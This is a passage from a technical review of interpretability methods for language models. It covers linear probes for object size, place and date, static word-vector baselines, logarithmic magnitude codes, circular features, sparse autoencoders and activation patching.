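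Correcting for the number of directions tried removes the weak correlations, but it doesn't remove effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than those from a random network. A random network still gives every token its own vector, so a probe can learn which tokens go with which label. For example, a probe fitted to "fire truck" and "dump truck" could place "tow truck" correctly even if the network had never been trained.

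Testing on held-out objects or comparing with a random-weight model doesn't remove a link between size and word frequency, so the experimenter still needs to choose small and large objects whose names appear about equally often in text.

### When a probe has learned only the category

A probe can pass on held-out objects even if it has only learned to tell animals from vehicles. For example, the base-10 logarithms of weight in kilograms are 0.6 (cat), 1.3 (dog), 1.8 (sheep) and 2.7 (horse) for four animals, and 3.2 (car), 3.3 (van), 4.1 (bus) and 4.6 (railway carriage) for four vehicles. A probe that predicts 1.6 for every animal and 3.8 for every vehicle has an R² of 0.72 across all eight objects, but an R² of 0 within each group.

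Scoring the probe by the share of pairs it gets right hides the problem just as well. The probe gets all 16 pairs of an animal and a vehicle right. If it guesses on the other 12, it will get about 79 per cent of all 28 pairs right, which is higher than the best score Kumar and colleagues got when they read physical size from vectors.

The remedy is to score the probe within each category. One way is to subtract each category's mean from the true values and from the predictions, and correlate the remainders. If the model has a graded code for weight, the probe should still rank the horse above the sheep and the bus above the van. This correlation will usually be lower than the overall one, because objects in the same category differ less in weight and small errors matter more, but it should be clearly above zero.

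### What static word vectors already contain

Place and date are a real case of the animal-or-vehicle problem. Gurnee and Tegmark had used probes on the names of places and historical figures to argue that Llama 2 represents space and time. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used the same places and figures to test how much of the read-out was available without a transformer. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name and fitted a linear probe to the averages.

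The table gives results for the same held-out items, about 6,700 places and 7,300 figures. The last two columns are correlations computed after subtracting the mean of each country or century, so they show how well a probe orders items within a group. Pythia-2.8B is a smaller open model.

| Vectors | R², latitude | R², longitude | R², year of death | Within country, latitude | Within century, year |
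|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, input vectors only | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Correct country or century, nothing else | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | – | – |

Static vectors account for roughly half the variation in all three properties. On Gurnee and Tegmark's scoring, fastText, the best of the static vectors, reaches 0.59 for places and 0.57 for year of death, while the largest Llama 2 model reaches 0.91 and 0.84. Llama-2-7B keeps almost all of its lead over static vectors when the probe may use only 300 dimensions, as many as GloVe has, so its longer vectors don't explain the lead. The third row averages the vectors that Llama assigns to a name's tokens before the first layer. These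 averages do no better than static vectors, so joining the parts of a long name doesn't explain the lead either.

The bottom row shows that a high R² is weak evidence of a map. Guessing the average position of each place's country would score higher than Llama. Within countries, Llama's ordering of places is weak and GloVe's is close to useless. Within centuries, nothing orders the historical figures usefully. Much of what Llama adds is putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

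Barenholtz also tried a stronger baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which learns one static vector for each Wikipedia entry and so can distinguish two people with the same name, unlike averaged word vectors. These vectors reached an R² of 0.79 for both coordinates and 0.80 for year of death. On the same items, Pythia scored 0.77 and 0.81 for the coordinates and 0.74 for year of death, and Llama scored 0.89, 0.90 and 0.82.

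The static Wikipedia vectors match Pythia on places in R², but their typical error is larger. Pythia's median error was about 1,190 kilometres, compared with 2,450 for the Wikipedia vectors and 760 for Llama. R² squares the errors, so Pythia must have made some very large ones for the two R² values to match. The comparison also favours the Wikipedia vectors, because the test items came from Wikipedia too and because each vector is already assigned to a specific entity, which a language model has to identify from the name.

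A probe could predict longitude from static word vectors by using associations with words that don't state a longitude. Places further east have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and places further west have vectors closer to those of American university names. Barenholtz tested groups of words by deleting the directions they span in the GloVe vectors. Deleting the directions for country names lowered R² for latitude by 0.095, compared with an average of 0.032 for random sets of words of similar frequency. Deleting the directions for words such as "north" and "south" lowered R² no more than deleting those for random words.

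#### What remains in the language model

Barenholtz also tested the probes on whole continents held out of training. Every set of vectors did worse than guessing the mean position, and Llama's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. Extrapolating is part of the difficulty, since a probe trained without the Americas has little basis for predicting longitudes that far west. But the probes also misplaced Europe by a median of more than 30 degrees of latitude. They did slightly better on dates. With whole periods held out, R² was 0.19 for Llama and 0.11 for Pythia, but below zero for every set of static vectors.

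The other test removed everything in Llama's hidden states that a linear map could predict from a place's country. Overall R² fell to almost zero, as expected, but a new probe fitted to what was left ordered places within countries with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude, compared with 0.35 and 0.23 for the original probe. Also removing what static vectors could predict lowered the new probe's correlations to 0.46 and 0.39.

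A probe fitted to the whole world presumably captures mainly the large differences between countries, so the table understates how much information Llama's hidden states contain about position within a country. A linear probe can't recover some of that information from the static vectors. Barenholtz's emphasis on coarse sorting is fair as a description of the published maps, but these correlations suggest that the hidden states contain finer information too. They don't show that this finer information forms a single map.

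The paper applies the same baseline to two properties further from object size. Averaged static vectors separated descriptions of pain from matched controls with an area under the curve of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for 25 language models. They also separated twelve emotions, at 0.84 to 0.88, in stories whose writers had avoided naming the emotion but could still use related words.

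The current version of the paper omits an analysis of 272 cities from an earlier version. The largest language model it tests is Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and bigger models might do better on the held-out continents. For object properties, static vectors did at least as well as BERT in some of the older comparisons.

### How text could produce an ordered geometry

If static vectors contain maps and timelines, something in the statistics of text must put them there. Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation that starts from how often words appear near each other. Let *q* be the number of times more often two words occur together than they would if writers used them independently. The association between the words is then

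*M = 2(q − 1) / (q + 1)*

Words have an *M* of 1 if they occur together three times as often as expected, 0 if they occur together exactly as often as expected, and −1 if they occur together a third as often as expected.

Earlier work had shown that training in the style of Word2Vec finds vectors such that the dot product of any two words' vectors approximately equals their *M*. The table of associations therefore determines how the words are arranged in the space, apart from rotations and reflections.

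Karkada and colleagues next assume that, for months, years or places, each entry in the table *M* depends only on the interval between the two words' values. January and February should then be associated as strongly as June and July, since both pairs are a month apart. They call this translation symmetry, because shifting both values by the same amount leaves the association unchanged.

When the scale wraps around, this produces a circle. For example, if each of the four seasons has an *M* of 1 with itself, 0 with its neighbours and −1 with the opposite season, the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these dot products. They lie on a circle in the order of the year.

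A scale with two ends gives an open curve. Suppose *M* is 1 for a word with itself and halves with each step along the scale, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The squared distance between two vectors is then 2 − 2*M*, so words one, two and three steps apart on the scale are 1.00, 1.22 and 1.32 apart in the space. On a straight line those distances would be 1, 2 and 3, so the curve bends at every step. The values stay in order, and distance still grows with the interval, but each extra step adds less.

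Karkada and colleagues prove that when there are many evenly spaced values, the main directions of the curve are waves. On an open scale, the strongest direction rises over most of the range, the next is high in the middle and low towards both ends, and later ones oscillate faster and contribute less. A linear probe can recover the value because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the approximation.

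These predictions agree well with word vectors trained on English Wikipedia. They also agree with hidden states from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, for months, years from 1700 to 2020, and US states. The deviations also make sense. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they are not interchangeable with others.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how closely text meets the assumption. They replaced each association between two months with the average for all pairs the same interval apart, and these averages accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the original associations. They also extended the theory to other kinds of symmetry, using musical chords and the positions of stars as examples.

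#### Removing the associations between months

The months still formed a circle in the right order after Karkada and colleagues removed the information about how often writers mention two months together, which suggests that the circle doesn't merely restate that information. They removed it by editing the table, setting *M* to 0 for every pair of months, as if writers combined months at random. Their abstract instead describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together.

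Their explanation is that other words also carry information about the season. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. January and February can therefore end up with similar vectors because they occur near the same words, even if they never occur near each other. Pairs of months fill only 144 entries in a table of 25,000 words by 25,000. Vectors of 1,000 dimensions can't reproduce every entry in that table, so they follow the pattern that many words share.

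The mechanism is easier to see in a much smaller table that contains only the months and ten strongly seasonal words. The months' associations with one another are still set to zero, yet the vectors again put the months in order. The number words "one" to "seventeen" couldn't produce this order because they aren't seasonal.

### Do object sizes meet the condition?

The simple version of the condition almost certainly fails for objects, because it would require the association between two objects to depend only on the difference in their sizes. A teapot is closer in size to a cat than a mouse is, but people surely write about cats and mice together more often than about cats and teapots. Objects also appear together because people use them together, as with a horse and cart. And sizes are not interchangeable in the way that months are, since what people do with an object changes at around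 the size of the human body.

An object's kind probably affects its representation more than its size does. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the finding that words occur together more often when they are close in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree of kinds and subkinds. The paper proves that, under mild conditions, the strongest directions in vectors learned from these co-occurrences separate the broadest branches of the tree, and weaker directions separate finer ones. Word2Vec-style vectors show this pattern, and so do the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. On this account, a probe for size will detect whether an object is an animal or a vehicle much more easily than it detects a scale of size.

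Size could still appear as a weaker pattern, because objects need not be associated with one another directly, as the experiment with the months shows. "Mouse" and "thimble" may both occur near "tiny", and "elephant" and "bus" near "huge". Karkada and colleagues also analyse a vocabulary in which words have yes-or-no attributes as well as a season. If the season and the attributes affect co-occurrence independently, they occupy separate subspaces and the circle remains. An object's size and kind are not independent, so their directions are likely to overlap.

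An experimenter could test this condition by grouping pairs of objects according to their kinds, such as two mammals or a mammal and a tool, averaging the associations in each group at each difference in log size, and measuring how much of the variation these averages explain. The experiments of Karkada and colleagues and Storan and colleagues concern times, places, chords and stars, so they do not show whether the figure for sizes would be close to the 87 per cent found for months.

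### What a textual origin does and doesn't settle

If fixed word associations are enough to predict latitude well, as Barenholtz's results suggest, then predicting latitude well from a language model's activations is not by itself evidence that the model has a map. The same applies to object size. A probe result should be reported with the score for static word vectors on the same objects, and with scores within each kind of object.

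The model may still use this structure. Barenholtz explicitly declines to conclude that language models lack internal models of the world. Patterns in text are also connected to the world. For example, writers mention skiing near December because that is when people ski. Similarly, the average face a viewer has learned comes from the faces they happen to have seen, and nobody concludes from this that the visual system doesn't use it.

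Language models also do more than store the pattern. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) points out that accounts based on co-occurrence explain a fixed geometry, whereas a transformer changes its vectors at every layer. For example, the static vector for "May" sits off the circle of months because the word is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt made it clear that the word was a month, this distortion faded from layer to layer in Gemma's hidden states. They also cite work in which models rely on such geometry for arithmetic with months and for deciding where to break a line of text.

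Static vectors could in principle pass the tests of order, distance and transfer, but not the test of use, because a static vector does nothing until some other system computes with it. A language model computes with its own vectors, so it could pass that test even if their structure came entirely from text.

A new probe can separate the model's contribution from that of the words more clearly than the published ones do. Barenholtz recommends items whose described place or date conflicts with what their names suggest, and notes that averaged word vectors can't handle scenarios in which one quantity changes but the wording barely does. For objects, one could compare "a 3-centimetre elephant" with "a 3-metre elephant". The phrases differ only in the unit of length, and "elephant" has the same static vector in both. If a size probe fitted to ordinary objects gives very different readings at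 "elephant", and the readings follow the number as well as the unit when both vary, the model must have combined the animal with its stated size.

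## Measuring the scale and shape of the representation

A linear probe that predicts the sizes of new objects shows that a model's hidden states contain those sizes in some form. It doesn't show how far apart the objects are in the representation, because the probe uses whichever weighted sum best matches the values the experimenter gave it. Measuring those distances requires other tools, which researchers studying language models have mostly applied to numerals, dates and written quantities instead of objects.

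### Weber's law

Psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical quantities, offers a prediction about spacing. Weber's law, named after Ernst Weber, who described it in 1834, holds that the smallest difference people can notice is a constant fraction of the magnitude:

*ΔS / S = k*

*S* is the magnitude, *ΔS* is the smallest noticeable difference, and *k* is the Weber fraction. Someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 for weight can barely tell 12 kg from 10 kg, and 120 kg from 100 kg, but can't tell 102 kg from 100 kg.

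A logarithmic internal scale would explain this, and so would a linear scale whose noise grows in proportion to the value. The base-10 logarithms of 10 and 12 differ by 0.08, and so do those of 100 and 120. A person who needs a difference of 0.08 on the logarithmic scale to tell two values apart therefore has a Weber fraction of 0.20 at every magnitude. Because both scales can produce the same behaviour, judgements that depend on ratios are weak evidence of logarithmic spacing unless someone also measures the spacing.

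*Numeric Magnitude Comparison Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to do this for language models. It tested the numbers one to nine in six small models, including BERT and GPT-2. People compare 1 with 9 faster than 1 with 2 (the distance effect) and 1 with 2 faster than 8 with 9 (the size effect). They also answer faster as the ratio between the numbers grows (the ratio effect). The study treated more similar vectors as equivalent to a slower answer. It found a strong distance effect, with an average R² of 0.95, but a strong size effect only for digits (0.84, compared with 0.52 to 0.60 for number words). These scores are inflated because the study averaged the similarities at each distance or size before fitting a line.

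### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, which Carlin and Kriegeskorte applied to brain scans, tests a theory against the distances between all pairs of items at once. For a language model, the experimenter measures the distance between the vectors for each pair and correlates these distances with the ones the theory predicts.

A linear code puts 1 and 10 a distance of 9 apart and 10 and 100 a distance of 90 apart, while a logarithmic code makes the two distances equal. The model might also code each digit separately, on a circle where 0 to 9 are arranged in order and 9 is next to 0. The last column below is for circles with a radius of 1 and numbers padded to three digits, so that 1 becomes 001.

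| Pair | Linear code | Logarithmic code | Circle for each digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 10 and 100 | 90 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 and 100 | 99 | 2 | 0.87 |
| 100 and 600 | 500 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| 100 and 900 | 800 | 0.95 | 1.18 |

Researchers often use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the distances. The theories still predict different orders. In a linear code, 100 and 600 are further apart than 1 and 10, while in a logarithmic code they are closer together. If each digit is represented on a circle, 100 is closer to 900 than to 600, because going from 1 to 9 takes two steps around the circle and going from 1 to 6 takes five.

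The distances in a table are not independent. With 26 numbers there are 325 distances, and one unusual vector changes 25 of them. A Mantel test allows for this by shuffling the 26 numbers instead of the 325 distances and recomputing the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows how high the correlation can be by chance.

### The dispute over numerals

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) describes three papers from 2025 that seem to contradict one another. AlQuabeh and colleagues examined the main directions in which hidden states vary and found logarithmic spacing. Zhu and colleagues trained linear probes, which worked best with the raw values as targets, and concluded that the encoding is linear. Levy and Geva concluded that models code each digit on its own circle.

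The first two findings conflict less than they seem to. Cacioli argues, correctly, that a smooth logarithmic code is close enough to straight over short ranges for a linear probe to succeed. If each number were placed on a straight line at its logarithm, the best linear prediction of the number from its position would have an R² of 0.96 for the tens from 20 to 90, but only 0.58 for the 26 numbers between 1 and 1,000 that Cacioli used.

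Curvature can account for the rest. Suppose a model places 1, 10 and 100 on an arch at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Neighbouring values are equally far apart, at √2, as in a logarithmic code. Yet a linear probe can recover the raw values exactly:

*value = 49.5x − 40.5y + 50.5*

The weighted sum *x* + 1 gives their logarithms, 0, 1 and 2, from the same three points. A probe can fit any values to three points in two dimensions, so this example shows only what is possible. With more numbers, the curve would have to bend through more dimensions for this to work. But a linear probe's success with raw values doesn't establish that the values are evenly spaced.

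Levy and Geva's finding that models represent numbers digit by digit raises a different problem. If a model stores only digits, it has no single code for a number's size, and an apparent scale could come from the way we write numbers. Cacioli also cites work by Veselovsky and colleagues in which the similarity between two numbers depended partly on how alike they are as strings of characters.

### A pre-registered test

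Cacioli tried to settle the question in a preprint, registering the hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. The two main models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). The stimuli were 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, 19 durations from one second to one year, and 14 distances from one metre to 1,000 kilometres. They did not include any objects. Cacioli put each stimulus into five short sentences and averaged the hidden states at the stimulus's last token.

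The distances between hidden states fitted the logarithmic prediction better than the linear one in both models, for all three kinds of quantity and in all 16 layers in the second half of each model. Correlations with the logarithmic prediction ranged from 0.68 to 0.96. The preprint also gives 0.68 as the lowest R², a different measure, so the lower figure is uncertain. For numbers in Llama, the correlations were 0.93 to 0.96 with the logarithmic prediction and 0.51 to 0.69 with the linear one.

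Cacioli also fitted a family of curves in which an exponent of 1 means linear spacing and an exponent near 0 means logarithmic spacing. The estimated exponent for numbers was about 0.01. The results for durations were less clear, and in Llama an intermediate curve fitted best at 9 of the 16 layers. A third model, Qwen 2.5, which Cacioli added after registering the study, also had logarithmic spacing for numbers, though with lower correlations. The version of Llama 3 without instruction training had logarithmic spacing for numbers too, which suggests that the spacing comes from the original training on text, where small numbers are far more common than large ones.

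These results are stronger evidence for a compressed scale than for a logarithmic one specifically. Cacioli acknowledges that a rank correlation would be similar for any smooth compression that keeps the values in order.

#### Digits and units

Cacioli compared the influence of a number's logarithm and its digit count to check that the scale was not just a by-product of how numbers are written. The logarithm accounted for 55 to 63 per cent of the variation in the distances, and the digit count for 8 to 15 per cent. A code that only separated numbers by digit count would not produce that result.

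The high correlations count against a code made only of digit circles, since such a code would put 10 closer to 90 than to 60. But the study doesn't directly test Levy and Geva's claim, which concerns the digits themselves. Only 15 and 150 of the 26 numbers have more than one non-zero digit, so the study provides little evidence about how a model codes a number such as 47, and digit circles could well exist alongside a compressed scale.

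The evidence for durations and distances is weaker, because Cacioli wrote each one in its natural unit. In both models, the vectors for equal quantities in different units, such as 120 seconds and 2 minutes, were less alike than the vectors for different quantities in the same unit. If the vectors mainly encoded the unit, with seconds, minutes, hours and days in order, the scale would look roughly logarithmic, because each unit is many times longer than the one before. Similarly, a probe can appear to read out a place's latitude when the model represents only its country.

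#### Does the spacing show in the models' answers?

Cacioli gave the models 1,500 comparisons of quantities in different forms, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Llama was right 78.5 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose from 75.2 per cent when one quantity was 5 per cent larger than the other to 89.2 per cent when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated Llama's Weber fraction from these answers as 0.20, within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25, though the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.36. Mistral's Weber fraction was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the quantities predicted its answers better than their ratio did.

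Llama matches people less closely than the shared figure suggests. In a standard model of human judgement, where noise grows in proportion to the quantity, someone with a Weber fraction of 0.20 would be right about 57 per cent of the time when two quantities differ by 5 per cent, and over 99 per cent of the time when one is three times the other. Llama did much better than this on the hard comparisons and much worse on the easy ones. It may have converted most of the expressions exactly and made errors that had little to do with how close the quantities were.

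Mistral's score of 50 per cent on plain digit comparisons may reflect the prompt more than the model. Cacioli concludes from this score that Mistral can't use its magnitude code to make comparisons. But both main models scored over 97 per cent on plain digit comparisons in a later experiment in Cacioli's preprint, so Mistral can evidently compare numbers when the question takes a different form.

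Both models performed at chance on durations and distances, scoring between 47 and 50 per cent, even though the spacing of their hidden states looked logarithmic. Cacioli describes this as geometry without competence. The models may instead have failed to convert units, since the questions asked them to compare, for example, a year with 200 days. Cacioli found that the models represented units separately but did not run the repeat with single units that the registered plan called for in that case.

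A prediction about precision also failed. Cacioli expected the inverse of the gap between neighbouring codes to fall as magnitude rose, but it did so in only some cases. We can learn little about the models from this failure, because the gap in a perfectly logarithmic code depends only on the ratio between neighbouring test values, which the experimenter chose.

#### A mismatch between layers

Cacioli then changed hidden states along a direction that tracked the logarithm of the number and measured the effect on the models' comparisons. At layer 5 of Llama, where the logarithmic spacing was weaker, the edits shifted the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as edits in random directions. At layer 23, where the spacing was clearest, they had 1.2 times the effect of random edits. The corresponding ratios in Mistral were closer together, at 2.9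 for layer 13 and 2.3 for layer 22.

Cacioli suggests that early layers hold magnitude in a form the model uses for comparison, while later layers hold a tidier summary that serves some other purpose. The evidence for this is thin. It comes from an exploratory analysis run after the registered one failed, and the preprint gives two different sizes for the effect at layer 23 (0.1 percentage points and 1.1). The direction came from a probe fitted to only 26 numbers, which it matched perfectly at every layer, so other directions would have done equally well.

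### Circles for days and months

A table of distances can show how far apart values lie without showing the shape they form. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for shapes that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that learn to express each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a dictionary of thousands. Many researchers treat each of these vectors, called features, as a separate concept.

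Engels and colleagues reasoned that representing a circle would require several features pointing in similar directions. They therefore grouped similar features and examined the hidden states rebuilt from one group at a time. In GPT-2, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in the states rebuilt from one group, and the months and the years of the twentieth century did so in the states rebuilt from other groups. The researchers also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B.

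Two-dimensional patterns are common, so Engels and colleagues also needed to tell whether a pattern was made of two one-dimensional features. Latitude and longitude vary mostly independently, so a map can be split into two such features. If a model gives each breed of dog its own direction, those features never occur together and can also be separated. A circle can't be split in either way, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position to two values. When they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features on both criteria, the groups for days, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

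Each circle lies in a plane, so a linear probe with two outputs can still read a position on it. The representation is still linear in this sense, and the study rejects only the idea that every concept lies along a single line.

Seven points on a ring could just be seven categories, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the positions between them are meaningful. They gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representation of the early phrase lay towards Sunday, and that of the late phrase towards Tuesday. They show this in a plot but give no score. The result is what we would expect if position on the circle tracks time continuously.

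The study may also explain Cacioli's mismatch between layers. Llama 3 and Mistral use their circular representations of days and months in calendar arithmetic. Engels and colleagues found that the models copy the starting day or month to the end of the prompt at around layers 15 to 17, after which changing it at its original position has little effect. If the models handle numbers in a comparison in the same way, editing the numbers at layer 22 or 23 would also have little effect, regardless of what the geometry at those layers is used for.

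### Testing a shape or learning one

Judging a representation's shape from plots depends heavily on visual judgment. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2025) instead tests candidate shapes against each other. Each candidate is a rule for how far apart two values should be. For a line, the distance is the difference between the values, and for a logarithmic line it is the difference between their logarithms. For a circle, it is the straight-line distance between their points on the circle, and for clusters it is 0 within a category and 1 between categories.

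For each candidate, the method finds the projection of the hidden states into three dimensions that best reproduces those distances. It then scores the projection on examples left out of the fit:

*stress = Σ (measured distance − predicted distance)² / Σ (predicted distance)²*

Lower stress means a better fit. Tiblias and colleagues applied this method to short passages in which three people do something at different times, followed by a question such as who did it first. They tested models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 70 billion parameters.

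Calendar dates fitted a circle best, and durations fitted a logarithmic line, with largely the same results across models. The shape also depended on the question. When the question about the same passage asked who was born in a particular season, the representations of dates formed clusters instead of a circle at the end of the prompt. One model may therefore have a graded code for a property in one place and a categorical code for it in another. Claims about the shape of a representation, like those about its direction, have to specify the task and the place in the model.

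The result for durations agrees with Cacioli's and has similar weaknesses. Tiblias and colleagues point out that the durations they chose were spaced logarithmically, so the compression could be an artefact of their data. Here too, equal steps from days to weeks, months and years would look roughly logarithmic. The smaller instruction-trained models also chose the right name out of three for at most 32 per cent of the duration questions, so again orderly geometry didn't guarantee correct answers. Different shapes often had similar stress, and the method can only compare the shapes that the experimenter included.

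#### The Manifold Probe

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, describes a method that learns the shape from the data. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year. The Manifold Probe adjusts the target as well. If *z* is the year and *h* is the hidden state, it looks for a function *f* and a set of weights *w* that make the sum of

*(f(z) − w·h − b)²*

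as small as possible over all the examples. The method requires *f* to vary by a fixed amount, since otherwise a function that is always zero would win, and it penalises functions with sharp bends. Having found the function of the year that the hidden states predict best, it finds the next best one that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. A further regression then finds the direction in which the hidden states move as each function changes. Together these directions trace the curve.

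Modell applied the method to Llama 2 7B, using the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020. The best-predicted function at every layer was very close to the year itself, so its R² was almost the same as that of an ordinary probe. The hidden states also predicted several other functions of the year. Modell recombined five of them into functions that each picked out part of the period and roughly separated the decades. The R² for these functions was between 0.34 and 0.44 on held-out titles.

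This shows with real data how a linear probe can read a curved code. The curve bends through several dimensions, but along one of them it rises fairly steadily with the year, and an ordinary probe finds that dimension. The decades are the evidence that the code is curved, because if the years lay along a straight line, no weighted sum could be high for the 1970s and low both before and after.

However, seven separate decade labels would produce similar functions, and a probe could combine them into a step function that closely follows the year. Modell found a similar pattern with 17,381 places in the United States, where many of the recombined functions picked out single states. Testing whether the representation preserves order within a decade or a state would help distinguish a smooth curve from a set of labels, as it did in Barenholtz's analysis of countries and centuries.

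The Manifold Probe would be hard to apply to object size. Modell expects the probe to need tens of thousands of examples for large models, but the biggest set of size ratings described earlier covers only 1,854 kinds of object. With so few objects, an experimenter would first have to reduce the number of dimensions in the hidden states, which could discard the ones that represent size.

### Do sparse autoencoders keep the curves together?

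Sparse autoencoders don't need labels, so they are useful for finding properties that nobody has thought to test. But each feature is a single direction, and representing a curve takes several. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways an autoencoder could represent a curve that occupies only a few dimensions. It could capture the curve with one small group of features that jointly represent every point. It could shatter the curve, so that each feature is active only on its own short stretch. Or it could do something in between, called dilution, in which many partly redundant features overlap along the curve.

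The researchers tested five types of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using concepts that included days, years, colours, age and temperature. They used 99 sentences of the form "They are 40 years old" for age, and 150 sentences giving a figure in degrees Fahrenheit for temperature. The results therefore concern numerals in a sentence, not how old or hot the model takes any particular thing to be. The researchers list age and temperature as lines, meaning progressions with two ends, though they describe the plotted shapes in general as curved.

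Dilution was the usual outcome. Adding a curve's next most useful features kept improving its reconstruction well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions the curve occupies. Bhalla and colleagues report this as an average over concepts and autoencoders, so it doesn't show whether age or temperature did better than the other concepts. A typical feature responded to a limited range of values that overlapped with the ranges of other features.

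The features for years are also relevant to the dispute over digits. Some responded every ten years, following the last digit, while others followed the decade. Bhalla and colleagues list the shape for years as a helix. A helix can combine an ordered scale with a circle for the last digit, because its height can rise steadily with the year while its angle repeats every ten years. Years are a special kind of number, but the helix makes it more plausible that AlQuabeh's and Levy and Geva's findings describe different aspects of the same code.

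The study also casts doubt on Engels and colleagues' method of searching for circles, which relied on features pointing in similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues took the top three features for each of colours, days and temperature, and found that similarity of direction did not show which features belonged together. Features for distant parts of a curve need not point the same way. Statistics on which features tend to be active together, or tend not to be, worked much better, and a search based on them found a temperature group without using labels. The test covered only nine features, but the result could help explain why Engels and colleagues found so few interpretable shapes, which they said they could not account for.

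A sparse autoencoder would probably fragment size in the same way. It might have one feature for tiny things, one for things the size of furniture and one for buildings, but none whose activation rises steadily with size. A single smooth curve in the model's representation could produce these features, even though they would look like a set of size categories.

### What this predicts for object size

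None of these studies measured how language models space objects by size. Lu and Golomb made the closest measurement described so far, and found only a weak correlation for static word vectors. Cacioli's correlations for numerals were far higher, but the sentences in that study differed only in the number. A mouse and an elephant differ in many ways besides size, and those differences also affect the distance between the model's hidden states for them. An experimenter would have to isolate the part of the hidden state that represents size, or compare only objects that are alike in other respects.

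If models represent object size as they seem to represent numerals, the spacing should be compressed. A dog should then be further from a mouse than from an elephant, as it is on a logarithmic scale of weight. Comparison errors should depend on ratios, so telling a 10-centimetre object from a 12-centimetre one should be about as hard as telling a 10-metre object from a 12-metre one.

The shape should be an open curve. If it bends enough, a linear probe could read either weight or its logarithm from it. The curve might be uneven, perhaps with a kink near the size of the human body, like those at the two world wars in the curve for years. Sizes stated in the text could be a separate problem. If models code centimetres and metres as differently as Cacioli's models coded seconds and minutes, they may place "a 300-centimetre elephant" and "a 3-metre elephant" at different points.

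A convincing test would also have to rule out the possibility that the model represents only a few ordered size categories. Handheld objects, furniture and buildings differ so much in size that equal steps between these categories would look logarithmic, just as equal steps between units of time do. Comparing animals of a similar kind avoids this problem. A cat weighs about 4 kg, a dog 20 kg and a sheep 63 kg. The gap between dog and sheep is more than twice the gap between cat and dog in kilograms, but it is smaller on a logarithmic scale.

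## Testing whether the model uses the representation

Probes and tables of distances only describe a model's hidden states. To test whether the model uses a representation found this way, an experimenter has to change the hidden states and see whether the model's answers change as predicted.

### Activation patching

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. Suppose the "clean" prompt is "Is an elephant bigger than a dog?" and the "corrupt" prompt is "Is a mouse bigger than a dog?" The procedure that *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) sets out would then run as follows:

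1. Run the model on each prompt and store the hidden states and the outputs.
2. Run the model on the corrupt prompt again, but at one layer and one token, replace the hidden state with the stored one from the clean run.
3. Compare the new output with the original output for the corrupt prompt.

If replacing the hidden state at "mouse" with the one at "elephant" changes the model's answer from "no" to "yes", that hidden state carries information the model uses to answer.

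Researchers often measure the output in logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The useful number here is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". The recovery score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

*recovery = (patched − corrupt) / (clean − corrupt)*

If the logit difference is −2 for the corrupt prompt, 3 for the clean prompt and 2 after patching, the recovery score is (2 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.8. The score is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean logit difference, but it can also fall outside this range.

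Every combination of layer and token needs its own run, so a thorough search of a large model takes a lot of compute, but a narrow search can miss the effect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes patching between sentences that begin "the linguist will see the student" and "the actor will see the student". The patches that changed the answer were at the subject in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in late layers. An experimenter who patched only the subject in a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

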